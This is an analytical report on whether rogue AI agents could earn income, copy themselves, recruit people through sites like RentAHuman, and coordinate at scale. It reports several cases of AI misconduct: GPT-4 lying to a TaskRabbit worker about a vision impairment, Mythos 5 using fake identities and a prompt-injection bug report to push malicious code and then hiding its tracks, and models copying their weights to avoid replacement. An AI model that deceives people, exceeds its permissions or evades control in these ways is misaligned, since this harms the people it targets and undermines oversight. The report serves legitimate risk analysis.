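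The possibility of crime is also the main reply to the objection that competition would push an agent's income down towards the cost of running it. Lawful companies do not offer to commit fraud, so their arrival does not reduce the proceeds of fraud. If the agent also steals its computing power, its running cost, c, falls close to zero and even a small income leaves a profit.

This reply is incomplete because human criminals can run agents too, often with more money and better hardware, and they would compete for the same victims. As attacks became common, banks and other targets would probably spend more on defence, which would lower the return from each attempt. Crime could finance early growth, especially in the months after a new ability appears and before others adapt, but it is much less likely to provide a dependable income for millions of copies. Even a modest criminal income could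 matter, however, because an agent could also use it to hire people.

### How well agents earn money in tests

Some of the earliest tests put an agent in charge of a small business. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, with another agent handling the simulated physical work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run. In its shortest run, it could not stock the machine, searched for a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. It then sent an urgent complaint about fees charged after the closure. A shop owner could step in, but a rogue agent has no owner, so one such episode could end its income.

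Newer models still struggle when this kind of work becomes more complicated. *AutoVend* (2026) gives agents a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse. Every restocking visit costs money, and goods earn nothing until they are in the machines. Four of the five agents tested in October 2026 did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for ordering and restocking. An agent that cannot do better than such a program would have trouble keeping w above c in a business with thin margins.

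Results on freelance work are better and have improved quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much paid remote work AI agents could automate. Its test has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture and video animation, and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each result with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

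The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the test came out in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The Decoder gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. Some of the gain came from better software supporting the models.

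These results give a rough idea of what an agent could earn. If clients paid only for acceptable work, and the projects the agent completed were worth the average of $600, a 15.8 per cent success rate would bring in about $95 per attempt, up from $15 at the test's launch. The agent would have to keep its total costs below $95 per attempt, including the costs of failed projects and of finding clients. It would also need clients who kept hiring it even though it failed about five jobs out of six.

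Success rates are higher on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks from 55 industries. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a pass rate of 45.9 per cent, just ahead of Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4 per cent. Gemini wrote 10.2 million tokens, or about 84,000 per task if that total covers the full set. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens, that output would cost less than a dollar per task, not counting the text Gemini read. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, incur costs of about $53 per agent-hour. An agent's running costs could therefore be a small fraction of a $95 income or exceed it, depending on the model and the job.

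None of these freelance or professional tests requires an agent to win a contract and collect payment. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and found that their tasks were well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. A rogue agent would also have to do the parts of the job that the benchmarks leave out, while using a false identity.

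### How well agents copy themselves

AISI uses simplified tasks in controlled conditions to test the skills an agent would need to spread across computers. Models' success rates on these tasks rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's view that models were still "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The models had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing power, and an agent that fails at either step cannot replicate.

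Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the process from start to finish. They told an agent to break into a second computer, install a model there and get the new copy working. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6 per cent of the time. Opus 4.5 reached 16 per cent that November, and Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent in February 2026. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded 33 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, and its rate falls to 15 per cent if refusals count as failures.

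The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. Some Qwen models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, the same rate as GPT-5.4. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B moved through three further computers on different continents in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single initial instruction.

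The targets were easy, with one simple weakness each and no further defences, and the researchers had provided machines powerful enough to run the model. A larger Qwen model also did worse at later steps of the chain, succeeding in 19 per cent of runs against the first target, 9 per cent against the second and 6 per cent against the third.

The growth of an agent population on stolen computers depends on how many times each copy can try to replicate before somebody removes it. At a 6 per cent success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one more. If copies average fewer attempts than that, the population dies out. Real targets with working defences would lower the success rate, and the owners of hijacked machines would limit the time available. More capable models would make growth more likely.

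Agents that can replicate will not necessarily try to. AISI had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts in the models it tested up to October 2025. Air and colleagues cite two studies in which models did try. Zhang and colleagues found that over half of the models they tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to suitable computers. Meinke and colleagues found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere when told they were about to be replaced. Both experiments gave the models a reason to replicate, so they do not contradict AISI's finding. They suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on the situation, and developers cannot control every situation an agent meets.

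### Rogue copies inside AI companies

An agent that stays on its developer's machines does not need to earn money or move its weights, so its growth depends mainly on whether anyone notices it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected their plausible robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

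## How agents recruit people and other people's agents

An agent with computing power still cannot collect a parcel from a depot that asks for identification. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* lists similar jobs on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. Some jobs, such as setting up hardware in an office or walking through a house to see whether anyone lives there, require someone to be physically present. Others, such as signing a paper form when the recipient refuses digital signatures, require someone with a legal identity.

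An agent may find it harder to manage without a legal identity than without hands. Banks, phone companies and many websites require proof of identity to open an account, and an agent has no passport. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that only about half of the jobs on RentAHuman require a body. Marketing campaigns and creative tasks are also common.

### One hire from start to finish

In February 2026, an agent called Clawdia advertised on RentAHuman for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to the door of Soho House in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Clawdia wrote that the drink was for "my human David" (quoted in Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*).

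*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how such a hire works. The agent's owner first connects it to the site through either an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models use outside services. The agent then posts a job with a price and instructions. It can also search the profiles by location and hourly rate and message someone directly.

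Next, the agent picks an applicant, and the site holds the payment in escrow while the worker does the job. The client pays an 18 per cent fee on top of the price of the job, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*. The worker uploads proof, typically a photo with a time stamp or location data, and the agent compares it with its instructions. If the agent approves the work, the site releases the money.

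Checking the result is the hardest step for the agent. It can test code by running it, but its only evidence about the Pepsi is the worker's photo. It could hire a second person to check the first one's work, at up to twice the cost.

Workers also risk not being paid. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report that one of the two followed an Instagram page, as a job on the site required, and sent a screenshot. The poster never accepted the application and paid nothing. The site listed 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of them had no recorded worker. Mehta and Deshkumar interpret this as a sign that posters take work without paying, although some may have withdrawn jobs they no longer needed.

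### Whether the employer is an AI

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 jobs that were publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Posters had submitted 99 of them (32.7 per cent) through a programmatic channel, 47 through MCP and 52 through the API. They had submitted the other 204 through the ordinary website. The site's server assigns the channel label according to how the poster logs in, so posters cannot choose it.

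A job sent through a programmatic channel came from a program, but that does not necessarily mean an AI decided to hire someone. A person can write a short script that posts twenty jobs, or can approve each job before an agent sends it. Conversely, an agent that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary website user, so the count misses its jobs. The 99 jobs are therefore a minimum for automated posting, as the paper argues, but not for hiring decided by AIs.

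The paper's other evidence of automation has the same limit. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names User, Claude and AnalogLabor. People rarely type that fast, but a simple script could. Seven software and design jobs from an account called Cursor Agent are more suggestive. They apparently came from an AI coding assistant passing parts of its work to people, perhaps without its user's knowledge.

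Workers have almost no way to tell who is hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used the API or MCP. The labels had become more varied by October, when Pérez Colomé cited an analysis by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT. It covered 779 jobs, of which 676 had the label "human" and 72 had a label for an agent or bot, but no one can verify the labels from the public data. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs. In autumn 2026, someone earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", although a human artist, Peter Weiler, had posted the job.

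Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for abuse by independently judging whether each of the 303 jobs raised a security concern. They disagreed on 24. They report a Cohen's κ of 0.86, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That looks too high, because if each of them flagged about 15 per cent of the jobs, 24 disagreements would give a κ of about 0.7, which is still good agreement.

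The paper sorts the suspicious jobs into six classes: credential and account fraud, identity proxy (posing as someone else), reconnaissance and verification, social media manipulation, authentication circumvention, and referral fraud. Its totals range from 35 to 51 jobs, or 12 to 17 per cent of the sample.

Some of these jobs were more harmless than their labels suggest. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance jobs came from a system that paid people to phone a public library, and the paper counts even the Pepsi delivery as a security concern. Other jobs did involve fraud, but some of the worst came through the ordinary website, including one seeking a software engineer to impersonate someone in job interviews. The study is stronger evidence that an open market for such work exists than that AI agents use it.

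### Sign-ups and paid work

RentAHuman attracted workers much faster than jobs. In its first days it displayed over 160,000 people and 81 agents, according to Financial Express. Within two weeks it claimed 539,000 registered workers. The journalist Reece Rogers tried to find work there that month and lowered his rate to $5 an hour. He "didn't make a single cent", according to the full title of his Ars Technica account, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

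One job can have places for hundreds of workers, and the 303 jobs in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample offered 12,049 places in total. The paper's inconsistent figures imply that between 0.8 and 2.4 per cent of these were filled.

The clearest count of finished work comes from the site's co-founder, Patricia Tani. Becher reports that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs by 11 March, which is less than one for every hundred people registered. That is about 145 jobs a day over the site's first 38 days. Even if every job had been a full day's skilled work, the site would have supplied the work of about 145 people, while the largest human employer has three million workers.

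Later figures cover registrations only. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no number for jobs completed or paid. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* repeats the founder's claim of $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Some of that revenue may have come from workers, who can buy verified accounts for $9.99 a month.

Hiring on the scale of the largest employers would also be expensive. Clubic found profiles asking for $10, $25 or $50 an hour. At $10, an eight-hour day costs $94 including the fee, so hiring three million people would cost about $283 million a day. That is nearly twice the cost of running three million copies at the $50 a day each assumed earlier. People are more useful to an agent for the few steps that software cannot do, and one person may be enough to open an account or move a laboratory sample.

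### Persuasion and deception

An agent can also get help by lying. In the best-known case, in 2023, METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. In its reasoning, which METR had asked it to write out, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model could not browse the web, so a researcher carried out its steps on the site.

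By July 2026, an agent could carry on a much longer deception without such help. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately leaving the internet open and switching off safeguards against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by inserting malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but a maintainer must approve them. Thubron, in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, describes how the agent researched the maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them. One identity insisted that the code was safe and another backed it up. The agent signed one report in Danish for a Danish-speaking maintainer,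 and it later edited a false report to hide what it had done. It told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

Scientific American reports that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The model may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Whether it did affects what we can infer about its motives, but doesn't change the pressure the maintainer faced.

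An agent can run several false identities with little more effort than one. A human fraudster has to write in each character's voice and remember what each has told the victim, whereas an agent can keep the voices and conversations on file. It can then use these characters to make a request look as though many people already agree with it.

Persuasion may also work without an elaborate false story. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. An agent with that ability might raise funds or find volunteers. But unlike a donor, who has to agree only once, a worker has to keep cooperating for days or weeks, with time to have doubts and ask other people for advice.

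AI can also encourage someone who is already planning a crime. Krook cites Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he committed the crime. Chail had formed the plan himself, so the chatbot did not recruit him, but an agent looking for accomplices could seek out people in a similar state of mind.

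### What the law says about an AI employer

An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to a contract or defend a lawsuit. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer asks whether the worker's contract is with the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account or the platform. In ordinary cases, the platform's terms and contract law provide an answer. RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible for the agent's actions and for paying anyone it hires, according to Clubic. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets a program form a contract on behalf of the person who uses it.

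It is less clear whether the worker counts as an employee. JURIST cites the UK Supreme Court's 2021 ruling that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company tightly controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. A court could reason the same way about an agent that dictates every step of a job. However, courts in Amsterdam and France have since ruled the other way on drivers like Uber's. A single ten-minute errand would also make a weaker case than months of driving.

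These rules work badly when an AI agent acts outside its instructions. An unpaid worker may then have nobody to sue, and a prosecutor may have nobody to charge. The law normally treats someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime as an "innocent agent" and holds the person who directed them responsible. Krook worries that when an AI directs the worker, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because the AI cannot have criminal intent, its user may have asked for something lawful, and its developer may have been unable to predict what it did. The AI could also split a criminal plan into errands that each look harmless, so no worker knows enough to object.

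Krook suggests making users and workers strictly liable, or responsible even without intent, for risks that are common knowledge. This would give workers a reason to ask who is hiring them, though on RentAHuman they would have had little chance of finding out.

### Agents that belong to others

Some agents that belong to other people are already looking for jobs. Primera Hora's *Las AI están buscando trabajo* reports on a WIRED investigation of agents that email news outlets offering to work as journalists. One, called Zack Addy, claims to have earned about $700 from writing and research. It runs on iLands, a platform where some agents must obtain tokens to keep operating, which may give them a reason to seek income. WIRED could not identify its creator or find out whether anyone had told it to look for work.

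Sam Ellis, another AI agent trying to work as a journalist, contacted the Philadelphia police for a story. Its creator, Marc Hamaker, temporarily disconnected it to adjust its controls after he discovered some of what it had been doing. Anyone who hires such an agent risks a similar interruption and also faces transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. The hirer cannot see the agent's other instructions and may have no remedy if the work is bad.

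Agents can also meet on social networks. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post and reply to one another while people watch. It soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned them and that the site did not check whether a poster was an AI. Like RentAHuman's profiles, the registrations are a poor guide to available labour. However, the software that connected agents to the site had them fetch new instructions from it every few hours, so whoever controlled the site could have sent orders to all the agents using it.

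An agent may be able to recruit other agents without their consent by hiding instructions in text they will read, a technique called prompt injection. Mythos 5 tried this during the AISI test by writing a bug report designed to trick AI coding assistants into running malicious code. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that a job advertisement or a worker's profile could also contain such instructions, though they found no example on RentAHuman.

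Whether agents would cooperate willingly with strangers is an open question. Agents that train together can develop habits that only their partners understand. Hu and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Hanabi, a card game in which players may give one another only limited hints. Programs trained by playing with copies of themselves made excellent teams, but they did very badly with partners from a separate training run because each team had its own code for hints. Language models have an advantage here because they can explain their requests in plain English.

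An agent that understands a request may still refuse it. Developers train agents to follow their owners' instructions and to ignore those planted by outsiders. An agent that has learned this well should be hard for another owner's agent to recruit, unless the work also helps it do its own task.

Agents in the AISI test both helped and attacked one another. Thubron reports that Mythos 5 left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents taking the test, with instructions for reusing accounts and tools it had created. Later agents found and followed them. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into an account that another agent had set up. The agents that accepted Mythos 5's offer were working on the same kind of challenge, so the help was useful to them, as it was to the OpenAI agents that worked together against Hugging Face. An agent working on an unrelated task, such as its owner's tax return, would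 not have had this reason to cooperate.

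## Economic models of how large an organisation of agents can grow

An agent that can obtain a million workers may, like a human employer, have no good use for most of them. If dividing work among more people always made each of them more productive, the largest firm in every industry would keep growing until it employed everyone in that industry. Economists have several explanations for why this does not happen, and we can check whether each applies to a workforce made up of copies of an AI agent.

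### What limits human organisations

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist. Economists of his day described an economy in which prices match supply to demand without central control, so it was unclear why anyone would need managers. Coase answered that a firm avoids many transaction costs, as economists now call them, because a manager's instructions replace separate bargains. A firm grows as long as organising one more piece of work internally costs less than buying it outside, and stops when the two costs are equal.

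Copies lower the cost of organising work internally because they are easy to recruit. But agents may also lower the cost of dealing with outsiders, and Coase's rule depends on the difference between the two costs. We therefore cannot tell from his theory alone whether organisations of agents will be larger than human ones.

Firms also have trouble getting employees to pursue the firm's aims. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The principal is whoever wants the work done, and the agent, in this older sense, is whoever does it. An employee may slack, hide mistakes or favour projects that lead to promotion, and supervision costs money. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as one part of AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act as their users intend. It notes that AI agents, unlike people, get no benefit from money itself.

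Copies have no careers to protect, so this problem may shrink between a lead agent and its copies, but it remains between the whole group and the people it works for. If training gives a model an unintended goal, every copy may have that goal, and the copies could then cooperate well with one another while serving their human principal badly. In a human firm, by contrast, someone is likely to object because employees have separate interests.

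Even loyal employees can act on instructions that have changed as they passed down through management. Oliver Williamson built his 1967 model of firm size on this loss of control. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) represents the loss with a factor β, less than 1, the share of control that survives each layer of management. After h handoffs, the share is β^h. Suppose that β is 0.9 and each manager directs ten people (both numbers are invented). Reaching a million workers then takes six handoffs, after which only 53 per cent of the original control remains.

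Copies could improve on this in two ways. A lead agent can send the same written brief to every worker, so no middle manager has to retell it. If this raised β to 0.99, 94 per cent would get through. Software may also let each supervisor direct more workers. If each directed 100, three handoffs would reach a million workers, and 73 per cent would get through even if β stayed at 0.9. But copies have less of an advantage in sending results back up, because one lead agent cannot read a million reports and other agents have to summarise them.

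Luis Garicano's 2000 model explains why organisations accept these layers. Training everyone to solve every problem would be expensive, so most workers learn to deal with the common ones and pass the rest up to a few experts. As Imas and colleagues put it, the hierarchy saves scarce attention by routing tasks to the right people.

Copies of one model have little use for such a hierarchy. The model is trained once and every copy has the result, so a copy that gets stuck gains little by asking another. A hierarchy is useful when models differ in price. In a hypothetical example, a small model costs $1 a task and solves 90 per cent of tasks, while a large one costs $20 a task and solves all of them. Trying the small model first and passing only its failures to the large one costs $3 a task on average, but this saving depends on detecting the failures.

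Frederick Brooks described another limit in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book on software projects. If n people all need to talk to one another, there are n(n − 1)/2 links between them, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the links. A group of 1,024 agents, the largest that *Agensh* runs, has 523,776 possible pairs. The number of pairs is the same when the workers are copies, but copies can maintain each link with less effort because they write quickly, are available at any hour and interpret words in much the same way.

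### The cost of keeping in touch

A simple calculation shows how much it would help to reduce the time each communication link takes. Suppose a link between two workers takes a fraction c of each worker's time. In a group of n workers who all talk to each other, each spends c(n − 1) of the day communicating. If c is 1 per cent, about five minutes of an eight-hour day, workers in a group of 101 spend all their time communicating.

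The group runs into trouble well before that. Its total useful work, measured in full-time workers, is

n × [1 − c(n − 1)],

which peaks at n = (1 + c)/2c, or about 50 workers when c is 1 per cent. By then each worker spends half the day communicating, so the 50 do the work of about 25, and any further recruits reduce the total. Cutting c to 0.1 per cent raises the peak to about 500 workers. For three million workers, roughly the staff of the largest human employer, to keep in touch with one another in half their working time, each link could take only about five thousandths of a second a day.

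A reporting tree needs far fewer links. Everyone except the worker at the top has one link upwards, which makes n − 1 links in all. Each link takes time at both ends, so the average worker spends

2c(n − 1)/n

of the day on them. For 101 workers and c at 1 per cent, that is about 2 per cent, and it stays just below 2 per cent for a million.

Some agents can spend far more time communicating than the average. If one lead agent directs the other 100 agents, each of them spends 1 per cent of the day reporting, but the lead agent spends the whole day listening. Making ten of them supervisors, with nine workers each, would cut the load on the lead agent and on each supervisor to 10 per cent. But a message between workers in different teams would then have to pass through four handoffs, up to the lead agent and back down. With β at 0.9, about 66 per cent of its content would survive.

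The tree calculation leaves out this loss of information and the delay at each layer. It also assumes that every link takes the same time, although a link near the top may have to convey the results of thousands of workers.

Some jobs also need direct links between teams. On the tennis club's website, for example, sending every question through the lead agent would be slow. If each worker needs direct links to k others, these take an extra ck of its time, however large the group is. A huge group could therefore work on a job whose parts have few connections. But if every part depends on every other, k grows with the group, and the links would eventually use up all of each worker's time, even if each link took little. Better organisation can help only if it divides the job in a way that leaves fewer connections.

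### Competence and coordination in *Organizing Intelligence*

Imas and colleagues combine the gains and losses from size in a single formula. In their illustrative example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^z × 1/(1 + m).

L is the workers' competence at the tasks themselves. The exponential term is the gain from dividing the work more finely. This gain rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off, and φ sets how large it can be. The term (1 + m)^z is the gain from building on colleagues' work, where z measures how well the workers coordinate. The last term is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues.

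As long as z is below 1, the gains from dividing work eventually run out while the losses continue. Output per worker therefore peaks at a best size of

φ/(1 − z) − 1.

In the example, φ is 7/4. The best size is 6 workers when z is 0.75 and about 57 when z is 0.97. L does not appear in this formula, so doubling the workers' competence does not change the best size.

This gives AI two different ways to surpass people. The paper calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is better than every human at every task. If such an AI coordinates only as well as the average person in the example, its best firm still has about seven copies. A "supercooperative" AI has z above 1, but may be no better than a good human specialist at the tasks. The same distinction applies to the example's human workers. Two coordinators who are poor at both coding and writing would produce very little alone, yet adding one to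 each team of six specialists raises the best size to seven. Each coordinator earns nearly ten times what she would get by staying out of production.

The best size grows quickly as z approaches 1. It is 174 workers at 0.99 and 1,749 at 0.999, and it reaches three million only when z is about 0.9999994. At exactly 1 there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising with the size of the firm, towards a limit of about 5.75 times L. When z is above 1, output per worker rises without limit. A larger firm can then always undersell a smaller one, so in a large enough market nearly all production moves to a single firm.

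Imas and colleagues stress that this is a property of the model. In practice, they expect regulation, competition between AI suppliers and limited capacity to prevent anything so extreme. Even within the model, the giant firm's headcount eventually starts to shrink, because as coordination keeps improving, fewer agents can produce everything that customers will buy.

The best size is the one at which output per worker is highest, not the largest at which a group can function. It matters to companies because a competitor of that size can charge less. An agent or a government that wants one huge project finished cares about total output, which keeps rising beyond the best size. The formula implies that three million workers would each produce about 26 per cent less than workers in a firm of 57 if z is 0.97, and 95 per cent less than workers in a firm of six if z is 0.75.

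Agents could therefore stay below the threshold of 1 and still work in enormous groups far better than people do. If z rose past 1, markets would change abruptly, but what a large group can do would change gradually. With z at 1.05, a group that grew from a thousand workers to three million would raise its output per worker by about half.

The values 0.75 and 0.97 are illustrative, not measurements of people. For current AI agents, Imas and colleagues cite early experiments by Toby Ord in which the exponent was between 0.48 and 0.68. If φ were also 7/4 for these agents, the best size would be two to five copies.

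### Large firms or large markets

Klein and Wieczorek expect specialised agents that belong to separate suppliers to make firms smaller in many industries. In older software, every pair of services that exchanged data could need its own connector, so the number of connectors could grow with the square of the number of services. If all the services use a shared standard, such as the Model Context Protocol, each needs only one connector, and the number of connectors grows in proportion to the number of services. Most of the remaining cost comes from checking results, so it depends on how many tasks the agents do and hardly at all on how many pairs they form.

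This works only if checking stays cheap. For a task that involves k agents, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking as

b × k^γ + d × q × k².

The constants b and d scale the two kinds of checking. The first term covers tests of each agent's work on its own, and γ is below 1 if the same tests can serve many tasks. The second covers checks that different agents' work is consistent, where q is the share of the agents whose work has to agree. With illustrative values of 1 for b and d and 0.5 for γ, a task that involves 100 agents needs 10 units of checking if their parts are independent, but 1,010 units if a tenth of the agents have to agree with one another. The paper presents the k² term as a worst case, and it looks too high here, since those ten agents form only 45 pairs.

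The predicted savings should therefore be greatest in research, drafting and other work that is easy to review or undo. Klein and Wieczorek exclude bank ledgers and safety-critical control systems, where a mistake in one part can make the rest wrong.

Where the conditions hold, the models suggest that a single orchestrator, software that assigns tasks and checks the results, could in theory manage millions of specialised agents. It would need to check only whether each result passed, not how the agent did the work. One buyer might then direct more labour than any firm has employed, while every firm involved stayed small. The size of the largest firm would therefore be a poor guide to how much labour one buyer could direct towards a single goal.

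Klein and Wieczorek expect firms to grow where knowledge changes slowly, as in logistics, because better monitoring will reduce the loss of control that Williamson described. In law, medicine and software, they expect firms to break up and work to move to outside specialists, because specialists can spread the cost of keeping up to date over many clients. Specialists would have less of an advantage over a workforce of AI copies, since a lead agent could write one update and send it to every copy.

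In a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Shahidi and colleagues look directly at transaction costs, which come from finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. AI agents may be able to do these tasks at very low cost. If so, firms could buy many things they now make themselves. An agent can compare thousands of suppliers and keep negotiating for months, because the delay uses only computing power.

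It can also hide who is buying. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of Disney, which bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers would not raise their prices. An agent that hired workers through many accounts could similarly conceal the size of its workforce.

However, easier transactions can make a market worse. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when job applications take almost no effort to send, employers receive far more of them and find it harder to choose. Markets full of agents may respond with fees and identity checks, which would bring back some of the transaction costs that agents had removed. An agent acting outside its instructions would find it harder than a lawful company to pay the fees and prove its identity, so it would have more reason to rely on copies of itself.

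### Why copies may coordinate less well than the models assume

Identical workers are a disadvantage when a job needs different skills. In an example from Imas and colleagues, each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer scores the reverse. The model combines the two scores with an average that penalises low scores, so either specialist alone has a competence of 1.8. A team of identical coders also has a competence of 1.8, however large it is, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. Teams of people with complementary skills can therefore outperform an AI that is better overall than any one of them.

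The same weakness affects checking. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the judgements of n copies reduces error only as much as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent checkers, and a million are still worth about ten. A correlated failure can therefore get past a very large number of reviewers. Using several different models would help, but they would no longer share the training that makes copies easy to coordinate. The formula applies to copies that judge the same question, so it does not limit what they can achieve by working on separate parts of a job.

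Copies can also receive conflicting instructions. One told to make the tennis site faster might remove features that another has been told to add. Changes of plan are a particular risk in a large group. If one copy in a thousand misses an update, a group of a million has a thousand agents still working on the old plan. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, report that agents do not always keep to their assigned roles over long exchanges, and that groups of agents are much easier to manipulate than a single model, partly because a defective member can affect the rest. An average coordination score such as z may not reveal a few agents that do a great deal of damage.

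Limited context makes it harder for copies to combine their work than to divide it. When a group splits up, a thousand copies can start from one copy's complete working state. But suppose each copy can take in a million tokens (an invented figure) and a lead agent has 100 workers with full contexts. Even if the lead read nothing else, it could take in only 10,000 tokens from each worker, or 1 per cent of what that worker had in view. The workers have to summarise, and the summaries lose information much as Williamson's layers of managers do.

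A shared memory outside the context would reduce this loss by letting the lead agent look up details when it needs them. Xian and colleagues say that such a memory has no exact equivalent in human organisations. But the lead agent still has to know what to look for, and it will not search for details to correct a misunderstanding that nobody has noticed.

The models' conclusions also depend heavily on numbers that their authors chose. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they assert, rather than derive, that γ is below 1. They also disclose that they founded Mantix, which builds software for businesses that use agents. Imas and colleagues call the formula in their example a little "ad hoc" and say that their results are not forecasts. Whether a giant firm appears in their model depends on whether z exceeds 1, which the theory cannot determine. They also assume that firms can rent any number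 of copies at a fixed price, although a firm that wanted millions would compete for a limited supply of chips.

Treating z as constant may be an even bigger simplification. Agents that coordinate well in a group of fifty might coordinate badly in a group of fifty thousand, because the larger group overloads a shared file or a supervisor that the smaller one hardly used. Imas and colleagues recommend measuring how output changes with the number of identical copies when each has the same amount of computing power. A result from one small group would be weak evidence about a workforce of millions, so researchers would have to repeat the measurement at several sizes and on jobs with different numbers of connections between their parts.

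## What happens to results when more agents are added

Several research groups ran experiments of this kind in 2025 and 2026, using between two and 1,024 agents. The experiments address two questions that are easy to confuse: whether more agents finish a job sooner, and whether a group can do something that one agent could never do, however long it worked. Speed is valuable in itself, for example to a company racing a competitor. But if speed were the only benefit, a small workforce could eventually achieve everything a large one could.

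### Speed and the labour it costs

Suppose that one agent takes a time T to finish a job and that n agents take T/n^λ. The speed-up is then n^λ, where λ is the parallelisation exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the number of agents halves the time. If λ is 0, extra agents make no difference. Because each of the n agents works for T/n^λ, their total labour is

n × T/n^λ = n^(1−λ) × T,

or n^(1−λ) times what a single agent needs. With λ at 0.5, 100 agents finish 10 times sooner and use 10 times the labour. With λ at 0.7, they finish about 25 times sooner for four times the labour.

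The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord of Oxford University estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considers very close to economists' estimates for human teams. If he is right, copies of a current model lose about as much from working in parallel as people do, despite the advantages they should have in theory.

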